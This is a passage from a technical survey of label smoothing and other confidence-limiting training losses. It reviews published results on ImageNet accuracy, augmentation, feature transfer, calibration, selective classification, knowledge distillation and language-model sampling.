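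### Training and validation accuracy on ImageNet

In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy and colleagues reported that label smoothing consistently improved accuracy on ImageNet by about 0.2 percentage points. In their table, it lowered the main error from 23.1% to 22.8%. The top-five error, which counts an image as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's top five guesses, fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. Their next change, to the network's first layer, lowered the main error by 1.2 points.

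Kornblith and colleagues compared nine losses more carefully. They used held-out training images to tune each loss and choose when to stop training, then trained a 50-layer network eight times with each. Three of the losses have not been described yet. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Cosine softmax computes logits from the angle between an image's features and each class's weights. Squared error penalises the distance of each logit from a fixed target.

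| Loss | Epochs | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 146 | 93.61% | 77.0% |
| Label smoothing | 180 | 93.62% | 77.6% |
| Squared-logit penalty | 180 | 93.04% | 77.7% |
| Dropout before the last layer | 172 | 92.25% | 77.5% |
| Extra weight decay on the last layer | 168 | 91.62% | 77.7% |
| Logit normalisation | 152 | 92.86% | 77.8% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 166 | 93.22% | 77.9% |
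| Cosine softmax | 158 | 92.47% | 77.9% |
| Squared error | 196 | 91.65% | 77.2% |

Every alternative except squared error beat cross-entropy by a statistically significant margin. Label smoothing improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or about 300 more of the 50,000 validation images classified correctly. With the Inception network it improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, close to the original figure, although the settings came from the 50-layer network.

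These gains do not depend on capping confidence. Sigmoid cross-entropy and cosine softmax did at least as well as label smoothing, though they lack its kind of finite optimum, and so did extra weight decay on the last layer. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for restraining the last layer in some way than for any particular target confidence.

Most of the alternatives had lower training accuracy than cross-entropy, as expected of regularisers. Label smoothing did not, perhaps partly because it trained for 34 more epochs. But at any given training accuracy, the regularised networks had higher validation accuracy than the cross-entropy network. Training accuracy is an imperfect test of whether a capped loss regularises, because a network can reach the target confidence on every training image and still classify them all correctly.

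Combining label smoothing with a squared-logit penalty brought no further gain. On held-out images from the ImageNet training set, accuracy was 79.9% with cross-entropy, 80.4% with label smoothing, 80.5% with the best squared-logit penalty, and at most 80.3% with both. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that the better losses work through similar mechanisms.

Their repeated runs also help in judging smaller studies. For each loss, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 0.2 percentage points between runs, so a difference of 0.3 points between single runs could easily be chance. Even the two most similar networks gave different predictions for 13.9% of the validation images.

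### Strong augmentation and mixed images

Kornblith and colleagues also trained networks with two stronger forms of augmentation. AutoAugment applies useful combinations of colour changes and distortions found by an automated search. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

| Loss | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | Mixup |
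|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 77.7% | 78.0% |
| Squared-logit penalty | 77.7% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 78.3% | 78.4% |

The gains from augmentation are reportedly similar for every loss. This holds for AutoAugment, which left the squared-logit penalty 0.6 points ahead of cross-entropy, but mixup eliminated that lead. The squared-logit penalty is the only capped loss among the three alternatives in the table. Mixup's blended targets already limit confidence, so a second limit may be redundant.

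A recent experiment partly supports this explanation. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 with every combination of AutoAugment, label smoothing at ε = 0.05, and CutMix. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

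*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested ε = 0.1 with a convolutional network and TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen, often severe transformation to each image. The table shows test accuracy in both studies.

| Data and model | Augmentation | Without smoothing | With smoothing | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
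| CIFAR-100, transformer | Crops and flips only | 48.53% | 49.19% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | AutoAugment | 55.22% | 55.60% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | CutMix | 55.12% | 55.11% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | AutoAugment and CutMix | 60.34% | 63.38% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | TrivialAugment | 96.62% | 96.66% | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | TrivialAugment | 80.20% | 80.30% | 5 |
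| Tiny-ImageNet, convolutional | TrivialAugment | 65.44% | 65.52% | 5 |

In the transformer, smoothing added 0.66 points by itself, 0.38 with AutoAugment and nothing with CutMix. With both, it added 3.04 points, even though each alone had reduced the gain. This might be a real interaction, but each figure comes from a single run. Training also stopped after 20 epochs without improvement, so one run may have ended at a worse moment than another. Santiago Toledo and Martínez list the lack of repeated runs as a limitation.

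The convolutional results are more reliable. All three gains were at most 0.1 points, smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit of smoothing can therefore disappear even with TrivialAugment, which does not mix labels. Siedel and colleagues also tried adaptive smoothing, which lowers the target confidence further when an image is more distorted. It helped when they used a single kind of distortion, such as erasing part of the image, but the benefit vanished as they added other kinds.

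### Small and large datasets

In *PENEX*, Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2025) compared both methods with cross-entropy on various kinds of datasets. They tuned each method separately, except on ImageNet, where they used default settings. The table gives test accuracy.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels flipped | 72.4% | 74.7% | 73.3% |
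| CIFAR-100 | 44.3% | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Tissue images | 82.6% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| BBC News articles | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| ImageNet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 64.1% |

Only the gain with flipped labels is clearly larger than the stated uncertainty, which is about 0.4 points for each CIFAR result. That uncertainty comes from resampling the test images without retraining the networks, so it leaves out variation between training runs. Kladny and colleagues chose the settings by validation cross-entropy, and the settings that give the best probabilities may not give the best accuracy.

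They conclude that these regularisers bring little benefit on a dataset as large as ImageNet. Their results fit that view, but default settings may have limited the benefit of the confidence penalty. Other ImageNet results vary more. Zhou and colleagues found that label smoothing raised a small transformer's accuracy by 1.7 points. With a 50-layer convolutional network, they measured 76.91% accuracy for label smoothing and 76.58% for the confidence penalty at β = 0.1. The benefit doesn't always disappear at this scale, but none of these experiments used a larger dataset.

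In *Label Smoothing++*, Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025) found some of the largest gains on two fairly small collections of video clips. Smoothing raised a pretrained video network's accuracy from 78.56% to 81.82% on one and from 45.88% to 49.74% on the other. On three text datasets, it raised a pretrained language model's accuracy by at most 0.13 points. These results don't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the task and the model changed as well.

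Their image results show a similar range. In their own experiments, label smoothing raised accuracy by 0.5 and 0.62 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet but slightly lowered it on photographs of house numbers. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, the change ranged from a drop of 0.32 points to a gain of 1.39, depending on the network. The CIFAR-100 baselines come from other papers, so differences in training may account for some of the range. Without smoothing, a 34-layer network even scores higher than a 50-layer one, at 79.38% and 78.79%.

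A better test of whether limiting confidence helps more on small datasets would shrink one dataset and keep everything else fixed. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen did this on MNIST with the Baikal loss, and its advantage grew as the training set shrank. But Baikal also changes the speed of learning, so the growing advantage may not come from limiting confidence. The evidence for a larger benefit on small datasets is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence that the benefit shrinks when other regularisers are used.

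### Reusing the features for other tasks

Engineers often train a network on a large dataset and then reuse its features for a different task. In linear transfer, the simplest form of this, they freeze the network and train only a new linear layer on its features. Kornblith and colleagues tested this on eight image datasets, tuning the strength of weight decay each time. On seven of them, networks first trained with label smoothing gave lower accuracy than networks first trained with cross-entropy.

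The next table shows results for four of the datasets. Cars contains 196 models of car, and Pets contains 37 breeds of cat and dog.

| Loss used on ImageNet | Class separation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.349 | 92.4% | 76.9% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 91.6% | 75.2% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 91.4% | 75.0% | 54.7% | 92.6% |
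| Extra weight decay on the last layer | 0.572 | 91.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% | 92.4% |
| Squared-logit penalty | 0.601 | 90.2% | 72.3% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 89.9% | 71.3% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 82.2% | 56.3% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Class separation measures how tightly the features of each class cluster:

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance over all classes).

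The distance between two feature vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. R², the measure of class separation, is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if the feature vectors within each class all point in the same direction. Across the nine losses, those with higher R² tended to have lower average accuracy on the new tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

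Kornblith and colleagues explain the result as a loss of detail within each class. A network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's classes needs to recognise a sports car but not identify its model. If training pulls the representations of all sports cars towards the same point, a new linear layer has less information for telling the models apart. This fits both the large drop on Cars and the improvement on Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes.

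They tested the explanation by varying the temperature of cosine softmax. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so dividing it by a higher temperature narrows the range of the logits. As the temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.05 and then 0.08, class separation rose from 0.236 to 0.634 and then 0.770, while accuracy on Cars fell from 62.9% to 38.6% and then 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6% at the first increase and did not change at the second. Beyond a certain point, greater class separation therefore made the features less reusable without improving accuracy on the original task.

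In another test, the researchers trained a new linear layer to recognise the original 1,000 classes from only 40,000 images. The cross-entropy features now did worst, and features that separated the classes more did much better. Greater separation therefore helps with classes the network has already learned, even with few examples, but makes it harder to learn new distinctions. The modified losses also did better in almost every test on unusual images of the original classes, such as sketches.

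How much accuracy falls in transfer depends on the experiment. On CIFAR-10, Kornblith and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while Zhou and colleagues found a drop of 6.8 points in the comparison described earlier. Both used a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues' cross-entropy baseline was 11 points lower than Kornblith and colleagues', so the two studies must have differed in more than the loss function, perhaps in how they prepared the images or trained the new layer.

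Fine-tuning the whole network almost removes the disadvantage. After Kornblith and colleagues retrained every layer on each new dataset, average accuracy was 86.2% for networks pretrained with cross-entropy and 86.3% for those pretrained with label smoothing. The choice of loss had mainly affected the last few layers, which fine-tuning also changes most. Label smoothing's gain on ImageNet did not carry over to the new datasets either.

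## Calibration, error detection and distillation

A capped loss usually changes accuracy only slightly, but it changes the predicted probabilities a great deal. Label smoothing often improves calibration, but it makes a network's confidence less useful for detecting its errors. It also removes information from the network's outputs that could help train another network through distillation.

### A target that ignores accuracy

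With ten classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing sets a target of 0.91 for the labelled class, regardless of how often the model is right. The table compares this target with the 0.999 confidence that a network trained with plain cross-entropy might reach. In this simplified example, each network has the same confidence in its prediction for every test image and splits the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes.

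| Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy, at 0.999 | Confidence minus accuracy, at 0.91 | Held-out loss at 0.999 | Held-out loss at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +19.9 points | +11 points | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| 91% | +8.9 points | 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 99% | +0.9 points | −8 points | 0.09 | 0.14 |

At 80% accuracy the cap removes nearly half of the overconfidence, and at 91% it happens to match the accuracy exactly. At 99% accuracy the smoothed network is underconfident. Its confidence is only 0.91, which gives it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8 percentage points and a higher held-out loss than the overconfident network.

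Temperature scaling can correct this by sharpening the predictions. A temperature of 0.66 widens the logit gap from 4.51 to 6.79, which raises the confidence to 0.99 and lowers the loss to 0.08. The safeguard that forbids temperatures below 1 would prevent this correction.

Real networks vary their confidence from one image to the next, but the same problem remains. If a share π of identical inputs belongs to a class, the smoothed loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of 0.9π + 0.01. A network that had learned the true frequencies would give 0.90 where the true frequency is 0.99, and 0.73 where it is 0.80. Smoothing improves calibration only when the network would otherwise be overconfident, because lowering its confidence then partly corrects the error. The size of the correction depends on ε, which engineers set before training, when they don't yet know how overconfident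 the network will be.

### Calibration during training and afterwards

Müller and colleagues compared label smoothing with temperature scaling on two image datasets and on English-to-German translation. The figures are calibration errors in percentage points, with the chosen temperature or ε in brackets.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
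| CIFAR-100 | 15.0 | 2.1 (1.9) | 2.4 (0.05) |
| ImageNet | 7.1 | 2.2 (1.4) | 3.5 (0.1) |
| Translation | 5.6 | 1.8 (1.13) | 1.9 (0.1) |

Label smoothing removed at least half of the calibration error in each case. Temperature scaling needed no retraining and did slightly better every time, although the researchers did not tune ε extensively on ImageNet.

The translation results show that good calibration doesn't guarantee a low loss. The smoothed network was better calibrated and produced better translations, but its held-out loss was higher than the ordinary network's at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried. ECE depends only on the top prediction, whereas the loss also depends on how a network divides the remaining probability. Smoothing spreads some of that probability over thousands of words that could not come next, which probably explains part of the higher loss.

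Calibration also accounted for only some of the improvement in translation. The system builds a sentence word by word with beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations and compares their total probabilities. Raising the ordinary network's temperature improved its translations a little, but they were still worse than the smoothed network's.

Mukhoti and colleagues made a broader comparison and argued for focal loss, which weakens the push towards confidence without reversing it. At γ = 3, its gradient is larger than cross-entropy's when the label's probability is below about 0.25, and smaller when it is above. In their image network, the last layer's weights were at first larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, when the cross-entropy network was becoming overconfident.

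Too large a γ can stall training while the predictions are still ambiguous. At γ = 7, the gradient at a probability of 0.5 is only about 5% of the cross-entropy gradient. Mukhoti and colleagues settled on γ = 5 for examples whose label has a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest.

The next table shows ECE in percentage points before and after temperature scaling, with the best temperature in brackets. Label smoothing used ε = 0.05.

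| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 19.05 → 4.43 (2.3) | 11.02 → 5.89 (1.1) | 8.56 → 4.12 (1.2) |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 3.23 → 0.92 (2.2) | 4.26 → 1.84 (0.8) | 1.56 → 0.84 (0.9) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 50 layers | 15.32 → 5.48 (1.4) | 15.23 → 6.51 (0.7) | 1.76 → 1.76 (1.0) |
| Newsgroup posts | 17.92 → 2.39 (3.4) | 4.79 → 2.54 (1.1) | 6.92 → 2.19 (1.5) |
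| Film reviews | 7.37 → 2.62 (1.8) | 4.84 → 4.11 (1.2) | 9.19 → 1.83 (0.7) |

In the full comparison of 11 combinations of data and network, label smoothing was better calibrated than cross-entropy in ten before temperature scaling, but worse in all 11 after it. Focal loss was the best calibrated of the three after scaling in every case, but without scaling it was worse calibrated than scaled cross-entropy in eight. An engineer who can set aside some held-out data therefore improves calibration more by temperature scaling than by changing the loss, and using focal loss as well brings a further, usually smaller, improvement. Focal loss made fewer test errors than cross-entropy in six combinations and more in five.

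A best temperature below 1 means that training left the network underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the wide smoothed network was right 95.8% of the time, slightly more than its target confidence of 0.95, so some underconfidence is unsurprising. The Tiny-ImageNet result is harder to explain, because the smoothed network got only 53% of the test images right, far below its target, yet its best temperature was 0.7. Its confidence must have been much lower on new images than on the training set, so the target alone does not predict whether a smoothed network will be overconfident or underconfident.

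Focal loss can also make a model underconfident, although it doesn't cap confidence. On the film reviews, it was less well calibrated than cross-entropy until a temperature of 0.7 sharpened its predictions.

These comparisons rely heavily on ECE, which has been criticised as a way to rank methods. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) warn that two studies of the same method can reach opposite conclusions because ECE depends on details such as the binning. They instead measure how much a correction improves a score such as cross-entropy on test data, which also reflects any damage to the model's ability to tell the classes apart. Smooth corrections did better on this measure than those that sort predictions into bins.

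Corrections after training do not always help. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) found that, of the methods it examined, only beta calibration, Platt scaling and Venn-Abers calibration improved the loss on average. Platt scaling resembles temperature scaling for two classes but adds an adjustable offset. Platt scaling increased the computing time for predictions by 47%, and Venn-Abers by 140%.

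Both of these recent studies compare corrections with one another, not with training losses. A fair test of a training loss would apply the same correction to every network before comparing their held-out losses, because a training loss that only changes the scale of the logits would no longer have an advantage after the correction.

### Declining to answer

A network can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. Suppose two models each classify 80% of images correctly. The first gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its correct and wrong predictions have the same confidence. The second gives 0.60 to every correct prediction and 0.55 to every mistake. Its average confidence is 21 points too low, but discarding predictions below 0.58 removes all the mistakes and keeps all the correct predictions.

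Selective classification uses this ability. The model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise declines, perhaps passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If a model answers 500 of 1,000 inputs and gets 10 of those 500 wrong, its coverage is 50% and its risk is 2%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower risk.

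If a model's probabilities were the true ones, the highest probability would be the best possible measure of confidence for deciding which predictions to reject. However, only the order of the confidences affects this decision. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, point out that raising every confidence to the power of 1,000 would ruin calibration without changing which predictions the model rejects.

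Temperature scaling preserves the order of examples by confidence when there are two classes, but not always when there are more. Suppose one image has a single competing class, with a logit 1 below the top logit, and another has nine, each 3 below. At a temperature of 1, the top-class confidences are 0.73 and 0.69. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.88 and 0.98, so the order reverses. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) cites an earlier evaluation of ImageNet classifiers in which temperature scaling improved selective classification for some models and harmed it for others.

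### Label smoothing and the ranking of errors

Xia and colleagues trained a 50-layer convolutional network and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, changing only ε between runs. They also trained a network that labels every pixel in street scenes. They left out mixup and CutMix, whose blended labels would have confounded the comparison.

Label smoothing slightly lowered the networks' error rate when they classified every input, but raised it when they classified only the inputs they were most confident about. On ImageNet, limiting the error rate among accepted images to 1% would have meant rejecting almost every image, whichever smoothed network was used. In one street scene, the ordinary and smoothed networks both misclassified part of the pavement as road. The ordinary network was very uncertain there, while the smoothed one was highly confident.

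In another test, the researchers mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not seen in training. They then accepted the most confident 10% of all predictions. The table gives the results for the convolutional network.

| ε | Photographs accepted | Errors on photographs | Sketches accepted | Errors on sketches | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
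| 0 | 7,940 | 94 | 1,148 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 | 1,666 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 | 2,280 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 | 2,362 | 647 | 10.0% |

At ε = 0.1, the usual setting, the number of accepted errors nearly tripled. As smoothing increased, more sketches were accepted, and a growing share of them were wrong. The trend was weaker for the transformer, whose overall risk rose from 1.4% without smoothing to 6.0% at ε = 0.3.

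The effect also appeared with a different convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and with a network that classified film reviews. It was weaker on two small tabular datasets, where the test sets contained few errors and the estimates were noisy.

Mukhoti and colleagues had found a related weakness when they used the entropy of the predictions to separate ordinary CIFAR-10 images from heavily corrupted ones. Their score is the chance that a random corrupted image gets a higher entropy than a random ordinary one. For the wide network, it was 81% with cross-entropy, 71% with label smoothing and 87% with focal loss. Temperature scaling changed each score by less than half a percentage point, although it greatly improved the calibration of the cross-entropy network on ordinary images.

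### Why smoothing blurs the ranking

Xia and colleagues argue that smoothing damages the ranking because a network fits some examples better than others. If the network fitted the smoothed targets perfectly, its confidence would fall but the order would stay the same.

They subtract the gradient of cross-entropy from that of label smoothing to isolate what smoothing adds. If P is the probability that the network's prediction is wrong, smoothing adds a downward push on the largest logit of

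ε(1 − P − 1/K).

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, smoothing's push against confidence is 0.085 when the chance of an error is 5%, 0.04 when it is 50%, and zero when it is 90%. Smoothing therefore pushes harder against the more reliable of two predictions with the same confidence.

Suppose a network gives its top class a probability of 0.91 on a training example. If that class is the label, cross-entropy pushes its logit up by 0.09, and label smoothing cancels this push, so the prediction stops gaining confidence. If the class is wrong, cross-entropy pushes its logit down by 0.91, and smoothing weakens this correction slightly, to 0.90.

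Measurements on images outside the training set fit this account. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed networks had larger top logits on their mistakes than on their correct answers, while the networks trained with cross-entropy had similar top logits on both. This is good evidence that smoothing has the kind of effect the theory predicts, though it does not show that the imbalance causes all of the damage.

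Negative smoothing should reverse the imbalance, but Xia and colleagues found that it can make training unstable. MaxSup penalises the largest logit equally whether or not it belongs to the labelled class, so in principle it should avoid the imbalance.

### Repairing the ranking

If a smoothed network's mistakes have unusually large top logits, a different measure of confidence can use that information. Cattelan and Silva proposed applying logit normalisation after training. They subtract the mean logit z̄, divide by the size of the resulting vector, and use the largest entry as the confidence score:

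max_k (z_k − z̄) / (Σ_k |z_k − z̄|^a)^(1/a).

Engineers choose the exponent a by testing a few values on held-out data and keeping the one with the lowest risk across levels of coverage. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes do not change.

The normalised score can differ between images with almost the same softmax confidence. For example, an image with logits of 2, 1 and −3 and another with logits of 4, 3 and −7 both have a softmax confidence of 0.73. With a = 2, their normalised scores are 0.535 and 0.465, so the second image ranks as less certain despite its larger top logit. For a smoothed network, the second image is also more likely to be misclassified.

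Xia and colleagues found that normalisation removed most of the damage from label smoothing and brought the smoothed transformer and the street-scene network close to their cross-entropy counterparts. It made little difference to networks trained with cross-entropy, whose top logits carry no extra information about errors.

Cattelan and Silva had tested normalisation on 84 published ImageNet classifiers before this explanation was available. With softmax confidence, the risk of one accurate model, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never fell below 5% at any coverage. After normalisation, it reached a risk of 2% at 55.3% coverage. Across the 84 models, a classifier's accuracy then almost entirely determined how well it did at selective classification. Some models did not benefit, and for those Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping softmax confidence.

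Xia and colleagues note that many of the published models with poor rankings were trained with label smoothing, which some of the papers didn't mention. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that smoothing causes the poor rankings. Normalisation produces a score for ranking, not a probability, so anyone who needs both has to calibrate the probabilities separately.

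### What a student learns from its teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and needs less computation to run. In the simplest version, the student's loss is the cross-entropy H(q, p), where q is now the teacher's prediction instead of a one-hot label.

A student network can learn from the teacher's small probabilities as well as its largest one. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.99 for cat, about 0.01 for dog and 0.000001 for truck. From the last two numbers, the student can learn that this cat looks much more like a dog than like a truck, which it couldn't learn from the label "cat" alone. Because such small numbers hardly affect the loss, engineers often divide the logits of both networks by a temperature above 1. At a temperature of 3, the teacher's probabilities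 become 0.82, 0.18 and 0.01.

A teacher that fitted its smoothed targets exactly would give dog and truck the same probability, and no temperature could separate them. To look for this loss of information inside the network, Müller and colleagues projected the outputs of the next-to-last layer onto the plane through the final-layer weights of three classes. After ordinary training, the images of each class formed a broad cloud. After label smoothing, the training images formed tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. New images spread from the corners towards the centre, so the network could still make less confident predictions about them.

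Smoothing also changed how similar classes were arranged. Without smoothing, toy poodles and miniature poodles lay close together, and some poodles lay nearer than others to the tench, a kind of fish. With smoothing, every poodle was about equally far from the tench. This loss of detail within classes is probably why smoothed features transfer less well to new tasks.

Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which of 600 training images was the network's input. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing. It ended only slightly above log 2 (0.69), the amount needed to tell the two classes apart. Identifying the exact image would take log 600 (6.40).

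Distillation from smoothed teachers therefore worked less well. On MNIST digits, an ordinary teacher with an error rate of 0.67% produced a student with an error rate of 0.74%. A smoothed teacher had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. The students differed by only 17 images in 10,000, and the ordinary teacher had used dropout while the smoothed one had not. A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, gave a similar result. Students of an ordinary teacher did better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, while students of smoothed teachers did no better than those trained directly and sometimes did worse.

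### The dispute over smoothed teachers

In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) reach the opposite conclusion. They accept that smoothing erases information but argue that most of it concerns classes that are easy to tell apart, such as poodles and fish. The tighter clusters leave more space between similar classes, which should make the student's task easier.

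They trained teachers with and without smoothing, and distilled each into 18-layer and 50-layer students at a temperature of 1. On ImageNet, using the smoothed teacher raised the smaller student's accuracy from 71.4% to 71.8% and the larger student's from 76.3% to 77.1%. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the gains were larger, 1.3 and 1.4 points. But smoothing also made the CUB teacher 1.6 points more accurate, so the students may have improved because their teacher was better. The ImageNet teachers were almost equally accurate, so the ImageNet result is stronger evidence that the smoothed outputs themselves help.

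*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) attributes the disagreement to temperature. In practice, a teacher trained with label smoothing keeps some information about which classes are similar, so it still gives a poodle of one breed some probability of being another. A higher temperature increases that probability and pulls the student's features for the two breeds back together, which undoes the wider spacing. The table shows student accuracy averaged over three runs.

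| Data and student | Teacher | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 18 layers | Ordinary | 71.5% | 71.3% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | Smoothed | 71.6% | 68.4% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | Ordinary | 76.5% | 76.2% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | Smoothed | 77.0% | 76.1% | 75.8% |
| Birds, 18 layers | Ordinary | 80.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Birds, 18 layers | Smoothed | 80.9% | 80.4% | 78.2% |

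Students of smoothed teachers became less accurate as the temperature rose, as the explanation predicts. At a temperature of 1, the 18-layer students did better with a smoothed teacher than with an unsmoothed one, but at 3 they did clearly worse. The 50-layer student on ImageNet only partly fits this pattern because it still did better with the smoothed teacher at 3, so the harm from a high temperature seems to depend on the student's size as well.

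Temperature does not fully resolve the dispute either. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Müller and colleagues kept the smoothed teachers at a temperature of 1 and varied it only for the ordinary teacher. Their result may instead have arisen because the small student gained a lot from an ordinary teacher at a higher temperature. Chandrasegaran and colleagues saw a mild case of this with MobileNet-V2, a compact network, on the bird photographs. Its best accuracy was 81.9% with an ordinary teacher at a temperature of 2, and 81.7% with a smoothed teacher at 1.

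They recommend using a smoothed teacher only at a temperature of 1. With each teacher at its best temperature, the smoothed one did better by 0.1 to 0.8 points for both the 18-layer and 50-layer students on both image datasets. Smoothing a teacher is therefore not the serious mistake that the MNIST result suggested, but there is good reason to avoid it when distilling at a higher temperature into a small student.

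## Limiting confidence in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up text. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. Training minimises the cross-entropy for the token that came next. To write text, software picks a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

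With a vocabulary of 50,000 and ε = 0.1, label smoothing gives the correct token a target of 0.900002 and every other token 0.000002. The target confidence is almost the same as with ten classes, but the logit gap that minimises the loss is 13.0 instead of 4.5, because a tenth of the probability is now spread over 49,999 wrong tokens. The lowest possible loss rises from 0.50 to 1.41. If a model fitted these targets exactly, about one in ten tokens sampled from it would be random, and only 12% of 20-token sentences would contain no random token. Translation systems mostly avoid this problem because they use beam search, which looks for likely sentences instead of sampling.

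*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and used label smoothing to train it for translation. The English-to-German vocabulary had about 37,000 tokens. The table shows how the strength of smoothing affected results on development data.

| ε | Perplexity | Loss per token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 1.54 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.92 | 1.59 | 25.8 |
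| 0.2 | 5.47 | 1.70 | 25.7 |

Smoothing improved the translations but made the predicted probabilities worse, whereas dropout improved both. Removing dropout raised perplexity from 4.92 to 5.77 and lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 24.6. The higher loss under smoothing comes partly from the lower targets themselves. Cutting the probability of every correct token by a tenth would add 0.105 to the loss, but at ε = 0.1 the loss rose by only half that, so the predictions may have improved in other ways. The paper gives one figure per setting, and the small difference in BLEU between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 is weak evidence that either setting is better.

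Müller and colleagues' smoothed translation system showed the same conflict. They also found that the lowest calibration error was a slightly better guide to the highest BLEU score than the lowest loss was.

### Many attempts at one problem

In mathematics and programming, a model can make many attempts at a problem if a program can recognise a correct one. Engineers measure success with pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is right. If each sample is right with probability p, then

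pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success (pass@100) is about 1.00 when p is 0.1, 0.63 when p is 0.01 and 0.10 when p is 0.001. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore barely changes pass@100, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 increases it greatly.

Pass@1 and pass@100 always rise and fall together on a single problem, but their averages over several problems can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.5 on one problem but lowers it from 0.01 to 0.001 on another. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 25%, while average pass@100 falls from 82% to 55%.

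Chen, Raventós and colleagues observed this in practice (*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, training it to give the answer directly, without any reasoning. They then tested it on 500 other problems.

| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
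| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training made single answers more accurate but large numbers of samples less useful. A 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. A model that guesses widely can hit a short numerical answer within thousands of attempts, so the high scores at pass@4K don't mean the model could solve most of the problems.

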